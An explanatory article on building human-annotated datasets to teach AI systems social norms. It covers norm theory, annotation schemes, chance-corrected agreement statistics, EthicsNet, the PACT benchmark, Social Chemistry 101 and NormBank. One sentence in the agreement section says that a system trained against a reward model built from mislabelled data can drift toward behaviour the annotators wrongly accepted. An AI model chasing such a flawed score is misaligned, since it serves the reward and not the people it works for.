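# Teaching AI systems social norms from human annotation of behaviour: the data needed and what is hard to label

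## What a social norm is and what it means to annotate one

Social norms are a group's informal rules for how its members should behave, such as where to stand in a queue, how loudly to talk on a train and whether to return a favour. Most people learn them without instruction and would struggle to write down more than a few. AI systems that talk with people, moderate their posts or share a room with them need some grasp of these rules, and human annotation is one way to provide it. Researchers collect descriptions or recordings of behaviour, ask people to label each one (for example, as acceptable or unacceptable, or as intended or accidental), and then use the labels to train or test a model.

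A social norm is a group's shared standard of acceptable behaviour, sustained by what members expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms differently, as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do in different situations, and gives sanctions a large role in sustaining them. A sanction is a reaction, such as a rebuke or exclusion, that penalises someone for breaking a norm.

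Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines social norms by two kinds of expectation. A person has an *empirical expectation* when she believes that enough of the relevant group follow the rule. She has a *normative expectation* when she believes that enough of them think she ought to follow it, and may penalise her if she doesn't. A rule is a social norm when people prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both beliefs. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person, and groups tolerate more deviation from some norms (brides wear white) than from others (favours should be returned).

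In this account, the behaviour can disappear when the expectations do, although nobody's character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a large band of thieves moving into an honest community. The residents stop expecting honesty from the people they meet, and so lose their reason to be honest themselves.

### Habits, values, laws and morals

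Habits and personal values can look like social norms. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is a habit because they would continue even if their neighbours stopped. A personal value is a belief about what people ought to do that someone holds whether or not anyone shares it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes a passing preference from a norm, which supplies a standard that applies beyond the moment. Values and norms can conflict. Bicchieri predicts that when people's own beliefs conflict with what they think their group believes, they will usually act on the group's supposed belief.

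Laws differ from social norms in where they come from and how much they spell out. A state issues a law at a known time, names the people it binds and fixes the penalty. Social norms mostly go unspoken, nobody can date their origin, and their penalties are informal, such as gossip, ridicule or being ignored. They also bring rewards, such as praise and status, which the law rarely offers for compliance. Because norms mostly go unspoken, anyone writing instructions for annotators must often put into words rules that the group itself never stated.

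Bicchieri distinguishes moral principles from social norms by testing the excuse "everyone else was doing it". The excuse is reasonable for not paying club dues but is no defence for killing prisoners. People's allegiance to a social norm depends on what others do, whereas their allegiance to a moral principle doesn't. She concedes that whether a sharp boundary exists is debatable.

Conventions also resemble social norms, and they include much of etiquette. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands causes brief confusion, mostly to her own disadvantage. People need only the empirical expectation to follow a convention, because they already want to coordinate with others. With a social norm, people usually have some temptation to do otherwise, and others are worse off when someone gives in to it.

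An annotator who marks a behaviour "unacceptable" may mean that it is illegal, that it is wrong, that people around here frown on it, or that she personally can't stand it. A form that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" records the same label in each case.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists make a similar distinction between practice and approval. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms, meaning what most others do, from injunctive norms, meaning what most others approve or disapprove of. They argued that earlier research had produced mixed results partly because it failed to separate the two, which sometimes influence behaviour in opposite directions. They studied littering, which people may disapprove of even in a place full of litter. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021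 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, which again found that the cleanliness of the surroundings influenced whether people littered.

In a 2009 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao compared the influence of what others do with that of what others think one ought to do. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to divide a sum of money with another. Some players learned what earlier players had done, some learned what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some learned both. Either kind of information affected players' choices when it was given alone or when the two agreed. When one favoured generosity and the other selfishness, only the information about what others had done made a difference.

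A model would learn different things from a dataset of what people approve of than from a dataset of what people do. A model trained only on approval could learn that people should give generously and still predict badly what they will do. If it were trained only on practice, it would learn that littering is fine wherever litter is common. Both datasets are valid, but people who use the labels need to know whether the annotators were judging approval or practice.

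Approval also divides into what people themselves think and what they think others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites interviews, reported in 1972, that asked landlords about renting to unmarried couples. All of them said they would do it, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. If these landlords had been annotators, the question "would you do this?" would have produced a unanimous yes, while "would others do this?" would have suggested an even split. Bicchieri uses the term *pluralistic ignorance* for the general condition, in which people privately dislike a rule, see everyone else obeying it, and mistakenly conclude that they are alone in disliking it, so the rule persists.

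Theories differ on whether a rule that everyone privately rejects is still a norm. On Bicchieri's account it is, since both expectations are in place. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, whose 2013 definition the encyclopedia also sets out, require that a significant part of the group hold the attitude in question and that a significant part know this. Such a rule seems to fail that test. The dispute matters for annotation because polling annotators for their own opinions captures a large part of the norm if norms consist of what people think, plus knowledge of it. If norms consist of expectations, the poll can miss the norm entirely, even when all the annotators agree.

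In a 2013 study, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found a way to ask about the shared standard instead of private opinion. Participants rated how socially appropriate various actions were, and earned money when their rating matched the most common rating among the other participants. Their best strategy was therefore to give the rating they expected most others to choose, even if they disagreed with it. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how other people would behave in versions of the dictator game. Annotation projects could borrow this method, but it is a poor way to find out what a minority thinks because it rewards people for guessing the majority view.

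### Why the norm is not in the recording

Suppose a camera above a bakery counter films a woman who walks past eight waiting people and gives her order. She appears to have jumped the queue, but the assistant may have just called her forward, or she may have been next in line and stepped out to let someone in a wheelchair through. The shop may also use numbered tickets, and hers has come up. In that case, a man who ignores the tickets and insists on being served by his place in line would be breaking the norm, even though he is waiting patiently and looks orderly. And in some places people don't queue at counters at all, so walking to the front is the normal way to buy bread.

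The movement looks the same each time. A longer recording might include evidence an annotator can reason from, such as a ticket machine, a nod from the assistant or a row of annoyed faces. But it can't show the rule itself, because the rule consists of what the people in the shop expect of each other. Bicchieri argues more generally that the actions norms prescribe lose their original meaning without the collective beliefs behind them. The annotator fills in those beliefs from her own experience, so if she grew up with different shops, her label may describe her home town's norms rather than the bakery's.

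The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986, roughly, that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who don't. This definition would suit annotation well, because a camera can film a rebuke, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections to it. Some norms involve no sanctions, and people often comply even when they are anonymous and nobody could catch them. An observer also has to recognise a sanction as one. A player who refuses to cooperate in a repeated game may be punishing her partner's last move or just looking after herself, and the two look identical. In the bakery, a customer who sighs may be rebuking the woman at the counter or thinking about something else.

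Norms also shape behaviour in ways that a camera does not record. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunter-gatherers went out alone to avoid sharing what they caught. A recording of a man hunting alone for this reason would show neither sharing nor a refusal to share, even though a norm of sharing explains why he is alone. The more closely people follow a prohibition, the fewer violations there are to film, so a dataset of ordinary life may contain no examples of what everyone agrees one must not do.

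### How people make an annotated dataset

Behavioural annotation means labelling text, images or video with the behaviour shown and, in some schemes, with the norms or values it expresses. The first step is choosing the items to label, which may be single sentences, short stories, photographs or clips. This choice limits what a model can learn. It can't learn how people wait elsewhere from clips of one bakery in one city, and clips that start when a woman reaches the counter leave out the moment when the shop assistant called her.

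The team then writes an annotation scheme, which is the set of questions, fields and allowed answers. For the bakery clips, the team might ask "does anyone walk past people who are waiting?" The answer is a factual label, which records whether a feature is present. The team might also ask "does anyone jump the queue?" The answer to that is a violation judgement, which records whether the annotator thinks someone broke a rule or norm. The scheme also limits how much detail annotators can give. If the only options are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", an annotator who thinks "it depends on whether they use tickets" has to pick one and cannot record her reason. Some schemes add a free-text field, a "cannot tell" option or a scale.

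Guidelines explain how to apply the scheme by defining terms, working through examples and settling awkward cases in advance, such as whether a person who rejoins a friend near the front has jumped the queue. Teams often run a pilot, look at where annotators disagreed, and rewrite the guidelines before the main round. This usually raises agreement, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show whether annotators now understand the question better or have dropped their own sense of the norm and adopted that of whoever wrote the guidelines.

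Annotators may be crowd workers paid by the item, trained students, members of the community shown in the clips, or language models used in place of people. Several annotators usually label each item, and the team combines their answers into one label, a step called aggregation. The usual method is a majority vote. If three annotators choose "acceptable" and two choose "unacceptable", the team labels the item "acceptable". That label doesn't distinguish the item from one that all five annotators found acceptable. Some teams instead keep the 3–2 split as a soft label.

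Finally, the team puts most of the items into a training set, from which a model learns, and holds out the rest as a test set, which the model does not see during training. Performance on the test set estimates how the model will do on new cases, provided the test items are new to the model. If one clip of an incident is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can do well by remembering the incident. Even without such overlap, the test covers only items of the same sort as the training items, labelled by the same sort of annotators.

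### Measuring agreement

Before relying on the labels, researchers check how often annotators agree. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 clips, and each marks 90 as acceptable and 10 as unacceptable. If they agree on 90 clips, both chose "acceptable" for 85 and "unacceptable" for 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator marks five of those as unacceptable.

An agreement rate of 90% sounds high. However, two people who never watched the clips and pressed "acceptable" at random nine times out of ten would also agree quite often. Chance-corrected statistics try to subtract this. Klein gives the general form:

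κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. The versions of the statistic differ mainly in how they define p_e.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, calculates chance agreement (p_e) from each annotator's own label rates. Both annotators would pick "acceptable" by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

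Free-marginal kappa assumes that an annotator who guesses would choose each allowed answer equally often. It is called "free-marginal" because annotators don't have to put a set number of items in each category, so the totals in the margins of the table of counts are free to vary. With two possible answers, p_e is 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The other convention gives 0.44 for the same labels on the same 100 clips. Many readers would call 0.44 mediocre and 0.80 good.

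The gap comes from how rare violations are. In the table below, raw agreement stays at 90%, and only the share of clips each annotator finds acceptable varies.

| Each annotator marks as acceptable | Clips (of 100) both mark unacceptable | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* calls it the base rate problem and suggests balancing the positive and negative cases when planning a study. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat the low values as a bias in Cohen's kappa and favour an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is about 0.88 for the worked example. Xie (2013) calls Cohen's kappa unreliable as a general measure and repeats a second complaint,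 that kappa can be higher when the totals are unbalanced. For example, when two annotators agree on 60 of 100 clips, kappa is 0.13 if one finds 60 clips acceptable and the other finds 70. It rises to 0.26 if the second annotator finds only 30 acceptable, although the two then differ far more about how common violations are.

For social norms, though, the low figure seems to reflect a real problem. In the last row of the table, the annotators never agree that a particular clip shows a violation, yet free-marginal kappa is still 0.80 because they agree on clips in which nothing happened. The defenders of the high figure also have a point. If 95% of the clips really are innocuous, the annotators deserve some credit for recognising that, and Cohen's formula attributes most of that agreement to chance.

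*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment (2002)* addresses this by measuring agreement on each label separately, a method that goes back to Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein. For each label, one doubles the number of clips on which both annotators chose it, then divides by the total number of times the two annotators used it. In the worked example this gives 170/180, or 94%, for "acceptable" and 10/20, or 50%, for "unacceptable". These figures are much more informative than either kappa because they show that when one of these annotators sees a violation, the other sees it only half the time.

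Even this 50% is based on very few clips. If the annotators discussed two of their disagreements and settled on "unacceptable" for both, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.59, though only two labels out of 200 would have changed. Collecting more violations makes the estimate more stable, which is a good reason to follow the Buffalo advice. But a balanced dataset no longer reflects how often people break the norm in ordinary life, and a model trained on it may predict violations too often.

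Researchers use the labels in three ways, and the rarity of violations causes problems in each. They can train a classifier, a model that predicts the label an annotator would give a new clip or sentence. If the training set contains few violations, the classifier has few examples of the cases that matter. They can also use the labels to supply a reward, usually through a reward model that scores another system's outputs or actions during training. Labelling mistakes do more harm there, because the system changes its behaviour to earn a higher score and can drift towards behaviour the annotators wrongly accepted. Or they can use the labels only as a test, comparing a model's answers with the human ones. On the bakery clips, a program that always answered "acceptable" would match either annotator on 90 clips out of 100, as often as the annotators match each other, but it would miss everyone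 who jumped the queue.

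## EthicsNet: the proposal for a public dataset of good behaviour

Nell Watson, a researcher in AI ethics, led EthicsNet, an early attempt to build a public dataset of good behaviour. She modelled it on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that researchers used to train image classifiers and compare them on a common test. In *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, the page for a prize challenge she ran in 2018, Watson argued that the field had principles and discussion but no data to train on. She wanted enough reasonably good examples for a machine to learn to behave about as well as a well-raised young child or a friendly dog. Members of the public would supply the examples through a task quick and simple enough for many to take part.

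Watson wanted mostly prosocial examples (behaviour that benefits or considers others), with a smaller number of antisocial ones. This makes sense because a system trained only on what is forbidden learns little about what to do instead. But good examples alone don't show where the limits are. A model trained only on examples of people waiting patiently in a queue can't tell whether someone may rejoin a friend near the front. Kindness and norm-following also overlap only partly. A norm requires people to wait their turn at a bakery, which hardly anyone would call kind, but no norm requires the kindness of letting a stranger go first.

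The comparison with ImageNet also has a weakness. People mostly agree that a photograph of a dog shows a dog, and everything they need to judge it is in the picture. One prizewinning entry in the challenge argued that ImageNet succeeded partly because its annotators agreed, its scope was narrow and accuracy was easy to understand as a score. It proposed labelling facial expressions, voices and gestures instead of ethical verdicts, so that a machine could learn from how people react.

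The challenge ran for eight weeks with a prize fund of $10,000. Its page lists 176 teams, though only about 20 had submitted anything three days before the deadline. Judges could award up to 30 of 100 points for viability, which included whether a small non-profit could afford the plan, and up to 10 for suitability across cultures. Watson said that many ways of building the dataset could fail, so she preferred to ask for advice before spending money on one.

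### Worley's case against a fixed dataset

G Gordon Worley won first prize with an entry arguing that EthicsNet shouldn't build a dataset in the usual sense at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans and other animals learn norms by acting in particular situations and having others correct them. They generalise later.
2. How a learner reasons about norms changes as its understanding of the world grows, so useful correction has to suit its stage of development.
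3. AI systems will learn norms in much the same way.
4. A fixed set of cases with answers attached gives a system no chance to act or to receive correction, so it is the wrong thing to train on.

Worley proposed collecting labels from the feedback people give while using an AI system for some other purpose. His example was a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. The assistant would observe how its owner behaves, do things for her, and learn from whether she liked what it did or would have preferred something else. It could also ask her about norms.

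This would help in the bakery example, where the recording doesn't include the rule about numbered tickets. An assistant that has just given its owner bad advice about queueing can ask her what it got wrong. The assistant would also collect labels on its own mistakes, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the mistakes its makers thought of. Worley overstates the contrast with a dataset, though, because saved feedback is itself a dataset. It differs from a fixed dataset in who acted in the recorded situations and when people judged the behaviour.

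Most of the argument depends on the claim that AI systems will learn as people and animals do. Worley argues that every agent known to learn norms does so this way, and that one shouldn't assume machines are an exception without a reason. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show that other ways fail. Language models have since learned many norms from written text without acting in any of the situations described. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, which is closer to what Worley had in mind, so these models don't fully support either side.

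Worley also assumes that the learner is motivated to discover norms, as young children are. He cites a 2016 study in which three-year-olds inferred a rule after seeing a single action. He doesn't say how to give a machine the same motivation, but a machine may not need it, since training can change a model in response to feedback whether or not the model seeks feedback out. If so, the comparison with children supports the proposal less than he suggests.

 

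A harder problem is that the owner's feedback measures what she likes, which may differ from what other people find acceptable. If she asks for a sarcastic reply to her landlord and likes the result, the assistant learns her taste. The landlord might have objected, but his reaction isn't recorded. People use assistants mostly for their own purposes, so this method would collect plenty of data on what pleases users and much less on what others expect of them.

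Worley admitted several drawbacks. Learning from live interaction proceeds at human speed, and EthicsNet would have to persuade large AI companies to build its feedback channel into their products, which seems inconsistent with the 30 points for viability. Users would also need cues about how sophisticated the system is so that they give it the right kind of correction. Adults give a small child flat rules, such as never to hit another child, and leave out exceptions they would explain to a teenager. Finding cues that work would take experiments. Finally, users from different cultures would correct the same behaviour in conflicting ways, and Worley knew of no settled method for resolving those conflicts.

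### From a public dataset to a personal token

Watson's later work kept the idea of public annotation but moved towards the individual user. Her review with Thiago Viana and Shujun Zhang found that tools for behavioural annotation had gained collaborative features and much automation, but that the field had no established practice for annotating large collections of mixed video, sound and text safely and efficiently. *Towards an End-to-End Personal Fine-Tuning Framework for AI Value Alignment* (Watson, Viana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system of ten modules to combine the methods. Its output would be a "token", a portable record of one person's values that other AI systems could look up.

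The process starts with a search for media using requests such as "show me things you think I would approve/disapprove of". A sanitation module then removes faces, tattoos and any words on clothing or in the background, and can replace the setting with a similar synthetic one. Next, software outlines people and objects and transcribes speech so the user can annotate in ordinary language. Watson and colleagues give the example "The man in the red shirt is being rude at around 1:28". Further modules check the annotations, remove near-duplicates and add synthetic examples.

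Sanitizing the clips protects the people in them, but it can also remove evidence an annotator needs. In the bakery, the sign telling customers to take a ticket is background text. If it is removed, a woman whose number has come up appears to be jumping the queue.

The seventh module turns annotations into a vector, a list of numbers in which each position stands for a behavioural norm and each number measures how closely someone follows it. The examples Watson and colleagues give of these positions, "environmental sustainability" and "social justice", are values rather than norms. Norms usually have conditions, which a single score can't capture well. For example, a high score for "don't interrupt" doesn't show that interrupting is acceptable to warn people of a fire.

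The last three modules generate scenarios, tune a model to the user and issue the token. A short questionnaire, which the team compares to Twenty Questions, would match the user to a similar synthetic persona with values typical of some culture or demographic group. Tuning would start from that persona, and the whole process should take no more than 30 minutes. The team had not settled how the token would change another company's model. The options ranged from loading a separately tuned model to pasting a summary of the user's values into their instructions.

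Watson, in the undated proposal *Personalized Fine-Tuning Token for AI Value Alignment*, describes labels that connect behaviour with the culture its norms come from and, where possible, with its consequences. The 2024 framework adds the value that the behaviour shows. For the woman who walks past the bakery queue, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry | What the annotator has to know |
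|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Goes to the counter ahead of eight people | What the clip shows |
| Value shown | Disregard for fairness | Why she did it |
| Cultural norm | Customers take turns in order of arrival | Which rule this shop uses |
| Consequence | Eight people wait longer | What happened after the clip |
| Annotator's own values, rated 1 to 5 | Fairness: 4 | Her own priorities |

Only the top row is a factual label that the clip alone can support. Watson's aims also conflict over whose standard the labels record. She wants annotators to state their own preferences instead of telling others what to think, yet she expects the labels to show what society generally approves of. The 1972 landlord interviews showed how much the two can differ.

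By October 2024 the team had pilot software for three of the ten modules, but had not validated it or invited the public to annotate. The team had also built a questionnaire of 147 questions about moral attitudes, which about 30 people, recruited ad hoc, tried. About 45% of them (13 or 14 people) said the process was intuitive and easy to navigate. Participants spent about ten minutes on it on average, and some gave up because of technical faults.

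Watson and colleagues report that the system generated distinct profiles, which they take to show that it captured differences in values. This is weak evidence, because 30 people answering 147 questions at random would almost certainly produce 30 distinct profiles too. The evidence would be stronger if people got similar profiles when they answered again a month later, or if a profile predicted its owner's answers to new questions. The pilot also didn't test whether a model tuned to someone's profile behaved more as that person wished. The team writes in the abstract that the pilot showed the framework makes values less complex to elicit, but they report no comparison with another method. They acknowledge the small sample and possible selection bias, and describe their fine-tuning experiments as only a limited success.

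The team also tested whether GPT-4 could supply a variety of moral viewpoints, using one scenario in which an unemployed friend asks a man called Gary for a loan. They asked for the most moral response and for what most people would do, had the model criticise its own answer, and then requested answers based on six ethical theories and seven values. The answers often involved some form of financial help and varied mainly in how generous Gary was, even though one of the theories was egoism. A test of one scenario on one model, now an old one, can't establish much, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model can replace human annotators who disagree.

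EthicsNet does not appear to have released a dataset of labelled behaviour. Watson and colleagues used other groups' datasets for their fine-tuning work, including Moral Stories, a set of 12,000 short situations. The only dataset they report releasing consists of questions from the Political Compass, a test of political attitudes that they think is probably seriously biased.

### When a preference conflicts with a norm

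Even a token that worked perfectly might contain no norms, because we can't infer what others in a user's group expect from her own values, however precisely she states them. Watson and colleagues could reply that combining many people's values would show where groups agree, and that a personal assistant ought to serve its owner. The system would still have to favour one side when the owner wants one thing and the people around her expect another.

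In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested whether models favour local norms or personal preferences when the two conflict. Their benchmark, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), describes a social situation and offers two actions, one that follows the norm and one that follows the preference. In one example, a guest in Japan would prefer to keep his shoes on in the host's home.

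The researchers took norms from two existing datasets, NormAd-ETI and CultureAtlas, which cover 75 and 149 countries. They had the language model GPT-4o write a plausible conflicting preference for each norm. They then varied the age and gender of the person acting and the other person, and whether the two came from the same country, nearby countries or distant ones. The 6,640 scenarios, three country relations and 16 combinations of age and gender make 318,720 items. Four annotators checked a sample of 200 and found 96% of the preferences plausible. The reported agreement of 0.926 is free-marginal kappa, which is high when nearly every answer is "yes".

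Of the six mostly small models in the main test, Llama-3.1-8B allowed the preference most often and Mistral-7B least often, in fewer than 1% of cases. Llama's rate is uncertain because it is 33% to 45% in some of the paper's tables and 74% to 78% in another, but the two models rank highest and lowest in all of them. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Borah and colleagues warn that this may reflect stereotypes in the training data.

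They also varied who wanted to depart from the norm. Larger versions of the models allowed the preference in 1.9% of cases when only the person acting wanted it, 8.7% when only the other person did, and 26.2% when both did. So even when neither person wanted the norm followed, these models upheld it in about three-quarters of cases. This could be right if other people present expect the norm to hold, but it serves nobody if the guest and host are alone and know each other's wishes. In real life the guest could ask about the shoes, but the two permitted answers don't include asking.

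An instruction to balance cultural norms with personal preferences moved five of the six models by about one percentage point, and DeepSeek by nearly eight. This is weak evidence against Watson's fallback of pasting a summary of one person's values into the user's instructions, although such a summary would be far more specific than a general request for balance.

Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in 63 scenarios and what most people would consider appropriate. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the personal preference over the norm.

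| Participants' country | What I would do | What most would find appropriate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

Brazilian participants allowed themselves more freedom than they thought others would approve of, while South African participants followed the norm more often than they thought others required. A dataset of personal choices would therefore overstate tolerance for the Brazilians and understate it for the South Africans. The figures are rough, since an even split would put only 40 people in each country, and participants judged scenarios set abroad as well as at home. The instructions also identified the option that followed the local expectation, which revealed much of the answer to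 the question about what others would find appropriate.

The models did poorly at predicting which scenarios divided people. The best correlation between variation in a model's answers and variation in human answers was 0.24. Telling a model the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help it match human rates. The average error fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. This mixed result casts doubt on the plan to start each user from a demographic persona.

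Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to earlier research in which people saw more variety within their own group than in others. High agreement among annotators can therefore be a sign that they know little about the culture. Five people who have never been to Japan may all label the guest's shoes the same way because they know the same one thing about Japanese homes.

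## Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank: writing norms down with their context

PACT took its norms from earlier datasets, where people had already written them down. For *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to write 292,000 *rules of thumb*, one-sentence norms that judge an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Three years later, another team built NormBank, which attaches each norm to a place, a role and other details of the situation. These details can determine whether a norm holds. The blender rule, for example, doesn't hold in the kitchen of a café that opens at six.

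### How workers wrote the rules

The workers wrote their rules in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 of these were titles of Reddit posts, roughly half from a forum for confessions and half from one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories. People usually write to advice columns about problems, so these sources contain far more conflict than everyday life does. The titles also leave out most of the story. For example, one situation reads "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", and a worker can't tell how serious her illness is.

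For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, and make sense to someone who hadn't read the situation. For a situation about telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, "Boats are expensive" failed because it contains no judgement, while "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" passed. The right level of detail was harder to specify. For "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", a rule that mentions Tuesday is too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague. The guidelines give "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" as a good answer.

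About 260,000 of the rules are unique sentences. The full set came from only 137 workers, an average of more than 2,000 rules each, and nearly all of the workers had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues claim to cover only the English-speaking cultures of North America, and even there the workers' answers varied somewhat with traits such as gender and education.

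### One situation through the whole scheme

In Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues give four rules for the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me". Two concern the friend, who shouldn't steal and shouldn't betray a friend. The other two concern the narrator: "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". The dataset keeps all four without deciding which should take precedence.

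Workers then answered a set of questions about each rule and the action in it. The table applies these questions to the narrator's two rules, using illustrative labels.

| Question | Allowed answers | "It is unacceptable to injure a person" | "It is OK to want to take revenge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should heed the rule? | Anyone in the situation | Narrator | Narrator |
| What kind of rule is it? | Morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | Morality | Morality |
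| Which moral concerns does it involve? | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Care | Fairness |
| How many people agree with the rule? | Five bands, from almost nobody to over 90% | Over 90% | About 50% |
| What is the action? | Free text | Injuring a person | Wanting to take revenge |
| Whose action is it? | Anyone in the situation | Narrator | Narrator |
| Is that person doing it? | Five steps, from "explicitly not" to "explicit" | Explicit | Probable |
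| Does one do it or experience it? | Agency, experience | Agency | Experience |
| How does the rule judge the action? | Very bad, bad, expected/OK, good, very good | Very bad | Expected/OK |
| How many people agree with that judgement? | The same five bands | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Is it legal where you live? | Illegal, depends/tolerated, legal | Illegal | Legal |
| How much cultural pressure do you feel about it? | Five steps, from strongly against to strongly for | Strongly against | Against |

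The judgement field records what the rule's author meant. A worker who thinks revenge is wrong still enters "expected/OK" for a rule that says it is acceptable, and shows her doubts by giving a lower estimate of the share of people who would agree. This keeps unpopular opinions in the dataset, labelled as unpopular.

The agreement questions concern what other people think, so they come close to the normative expectations in Bicchieri's account, although they don't specify which people. No annotation field covers empirical expectations. Forbes and colleagues link cultural pressure to descriptive norms, but they use the term for what people feel pushed to do, whereas Cialdini and colleagues used it for what most people do.

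"Expected/OK" also covers both what society expects, such as showing up to work on time, and what it merely allows, such as wanting revenge. People using the data can separate the two if they also read the cultural pressure field. Language models have had trouble with this distinction too. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about basic steps, such as inferring that an obligatory act is also permitted.

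Combining the fields loses information. To plot the data, Forbes and colleagues multiplied the judgement (from −2 for "very bad" to 2 for "very good") by the expected agreement (from 0 to 4), while conceding that ordered labels aren't really numbers. An act scores −4 if half of people agree that it is very bad, but also if nearly everyone agrees that it is merely bad. A system meant to avoid giving offence would need to treat these cases differently, because the first act will outrage some people and leave others indifferent.

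### What models learned from the rules

Forbes and colleagues trained language models, including GPT-2 and T5, to write rules for new situations. People rated the relevance of T5's rules at 2.78 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random from the dataset. In a harder test, the models had to write rules that fit labels chosen in advance, such as a rule about something legal that people feel pressure not to do. The table shows how well the rules matched the requested labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

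| Requested label | Largest GPT-2 | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the action | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Share of people who agree with the rule | 0.38 | 0.41 |

GPT-2 had learned something about judgement and pressure. Its highest score of the four was for legality, but a random rule did equally well there, presumably because most of what people write about is legal. GPT-2 also did no better than a random rule on how many people would agree.

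Models can now write relevant norms with little or no special training. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write the norms that apply to a question and gave them to a second, smaller model, which wrote the answer. They tested this on SafeWorld, a set of questions with reference norms from different cultures. The small model mentioned at least one reference norm in 52.4% of its answers on its own, and in 72.7% when given norms from a larger model that had no special training. Training the larger model on 1,290 synthetic examples, built from 610 of PACT's norms, raised the figure only to 76.8%. With norms from Claude Opus 5.5, also without special training, the figure was 84.3%.

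The trained model did have higher precision. On average, 53.2% of the normative claims in the answers it guided matched the reference norms, compared with 49.4% for Opus. But another language model did this scoring. When two people scored a sample of 50 questions, an untrained model given three examples did slightly better than the trained one on both measures.

### What one sentence leaves out

Under the guidelines, Social Chemistry's workers had to leave out details so that a rule would apply to more than one situation, which also removed exceptions. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) took about 10,000 of the rules and asked five workers to extend each one with a clause beginning "especially if" and another beginning "unless". For example, "You should help your family with funeral expenses" applies more strongly if they have asked for help, and less strongly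 if you can't afford it.

The workers wrote about 46,000 exceptions, or nearly five per rule, although they could have answered that a rule had none. Some must be repeats, and people paid to find exceptions will tend to find them. Still, most of the exceptions were real. Other workers, who didn't know which kind of clause they were reading, recognised about 85% of them as weakening the rule.

RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, distinguished exceptions from supporting clauses correctly 86.2% of the time, almost as often as people did (87.6%). Given only the added clause, without the rule, it was still right 71.6% of the time, compared with about 52% for guessing. Much of its accuracy therefore came from the way people phrase exceptions, which can be learned without any knowledge of the norm.

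Social Chemistry's scheme gives workers no way to record an exception to a rule, other than the "depends" option under legality. A worker who thinks a rule holds only in some situations might estimate that about 50% of people agree with it. A worker who thinks the rule is clear but that people are divided over it would give the same label. More annotators wouldn't help a model distinguish the two cases, because the form has no place for workers to give their reasons.

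### NormBank's frame for a situation

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms, each recorded with the conditions under which it holds. In its main example, drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but not of the barista on shift. NormBank is a different resource from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection that includes Social Chemistry's rules.

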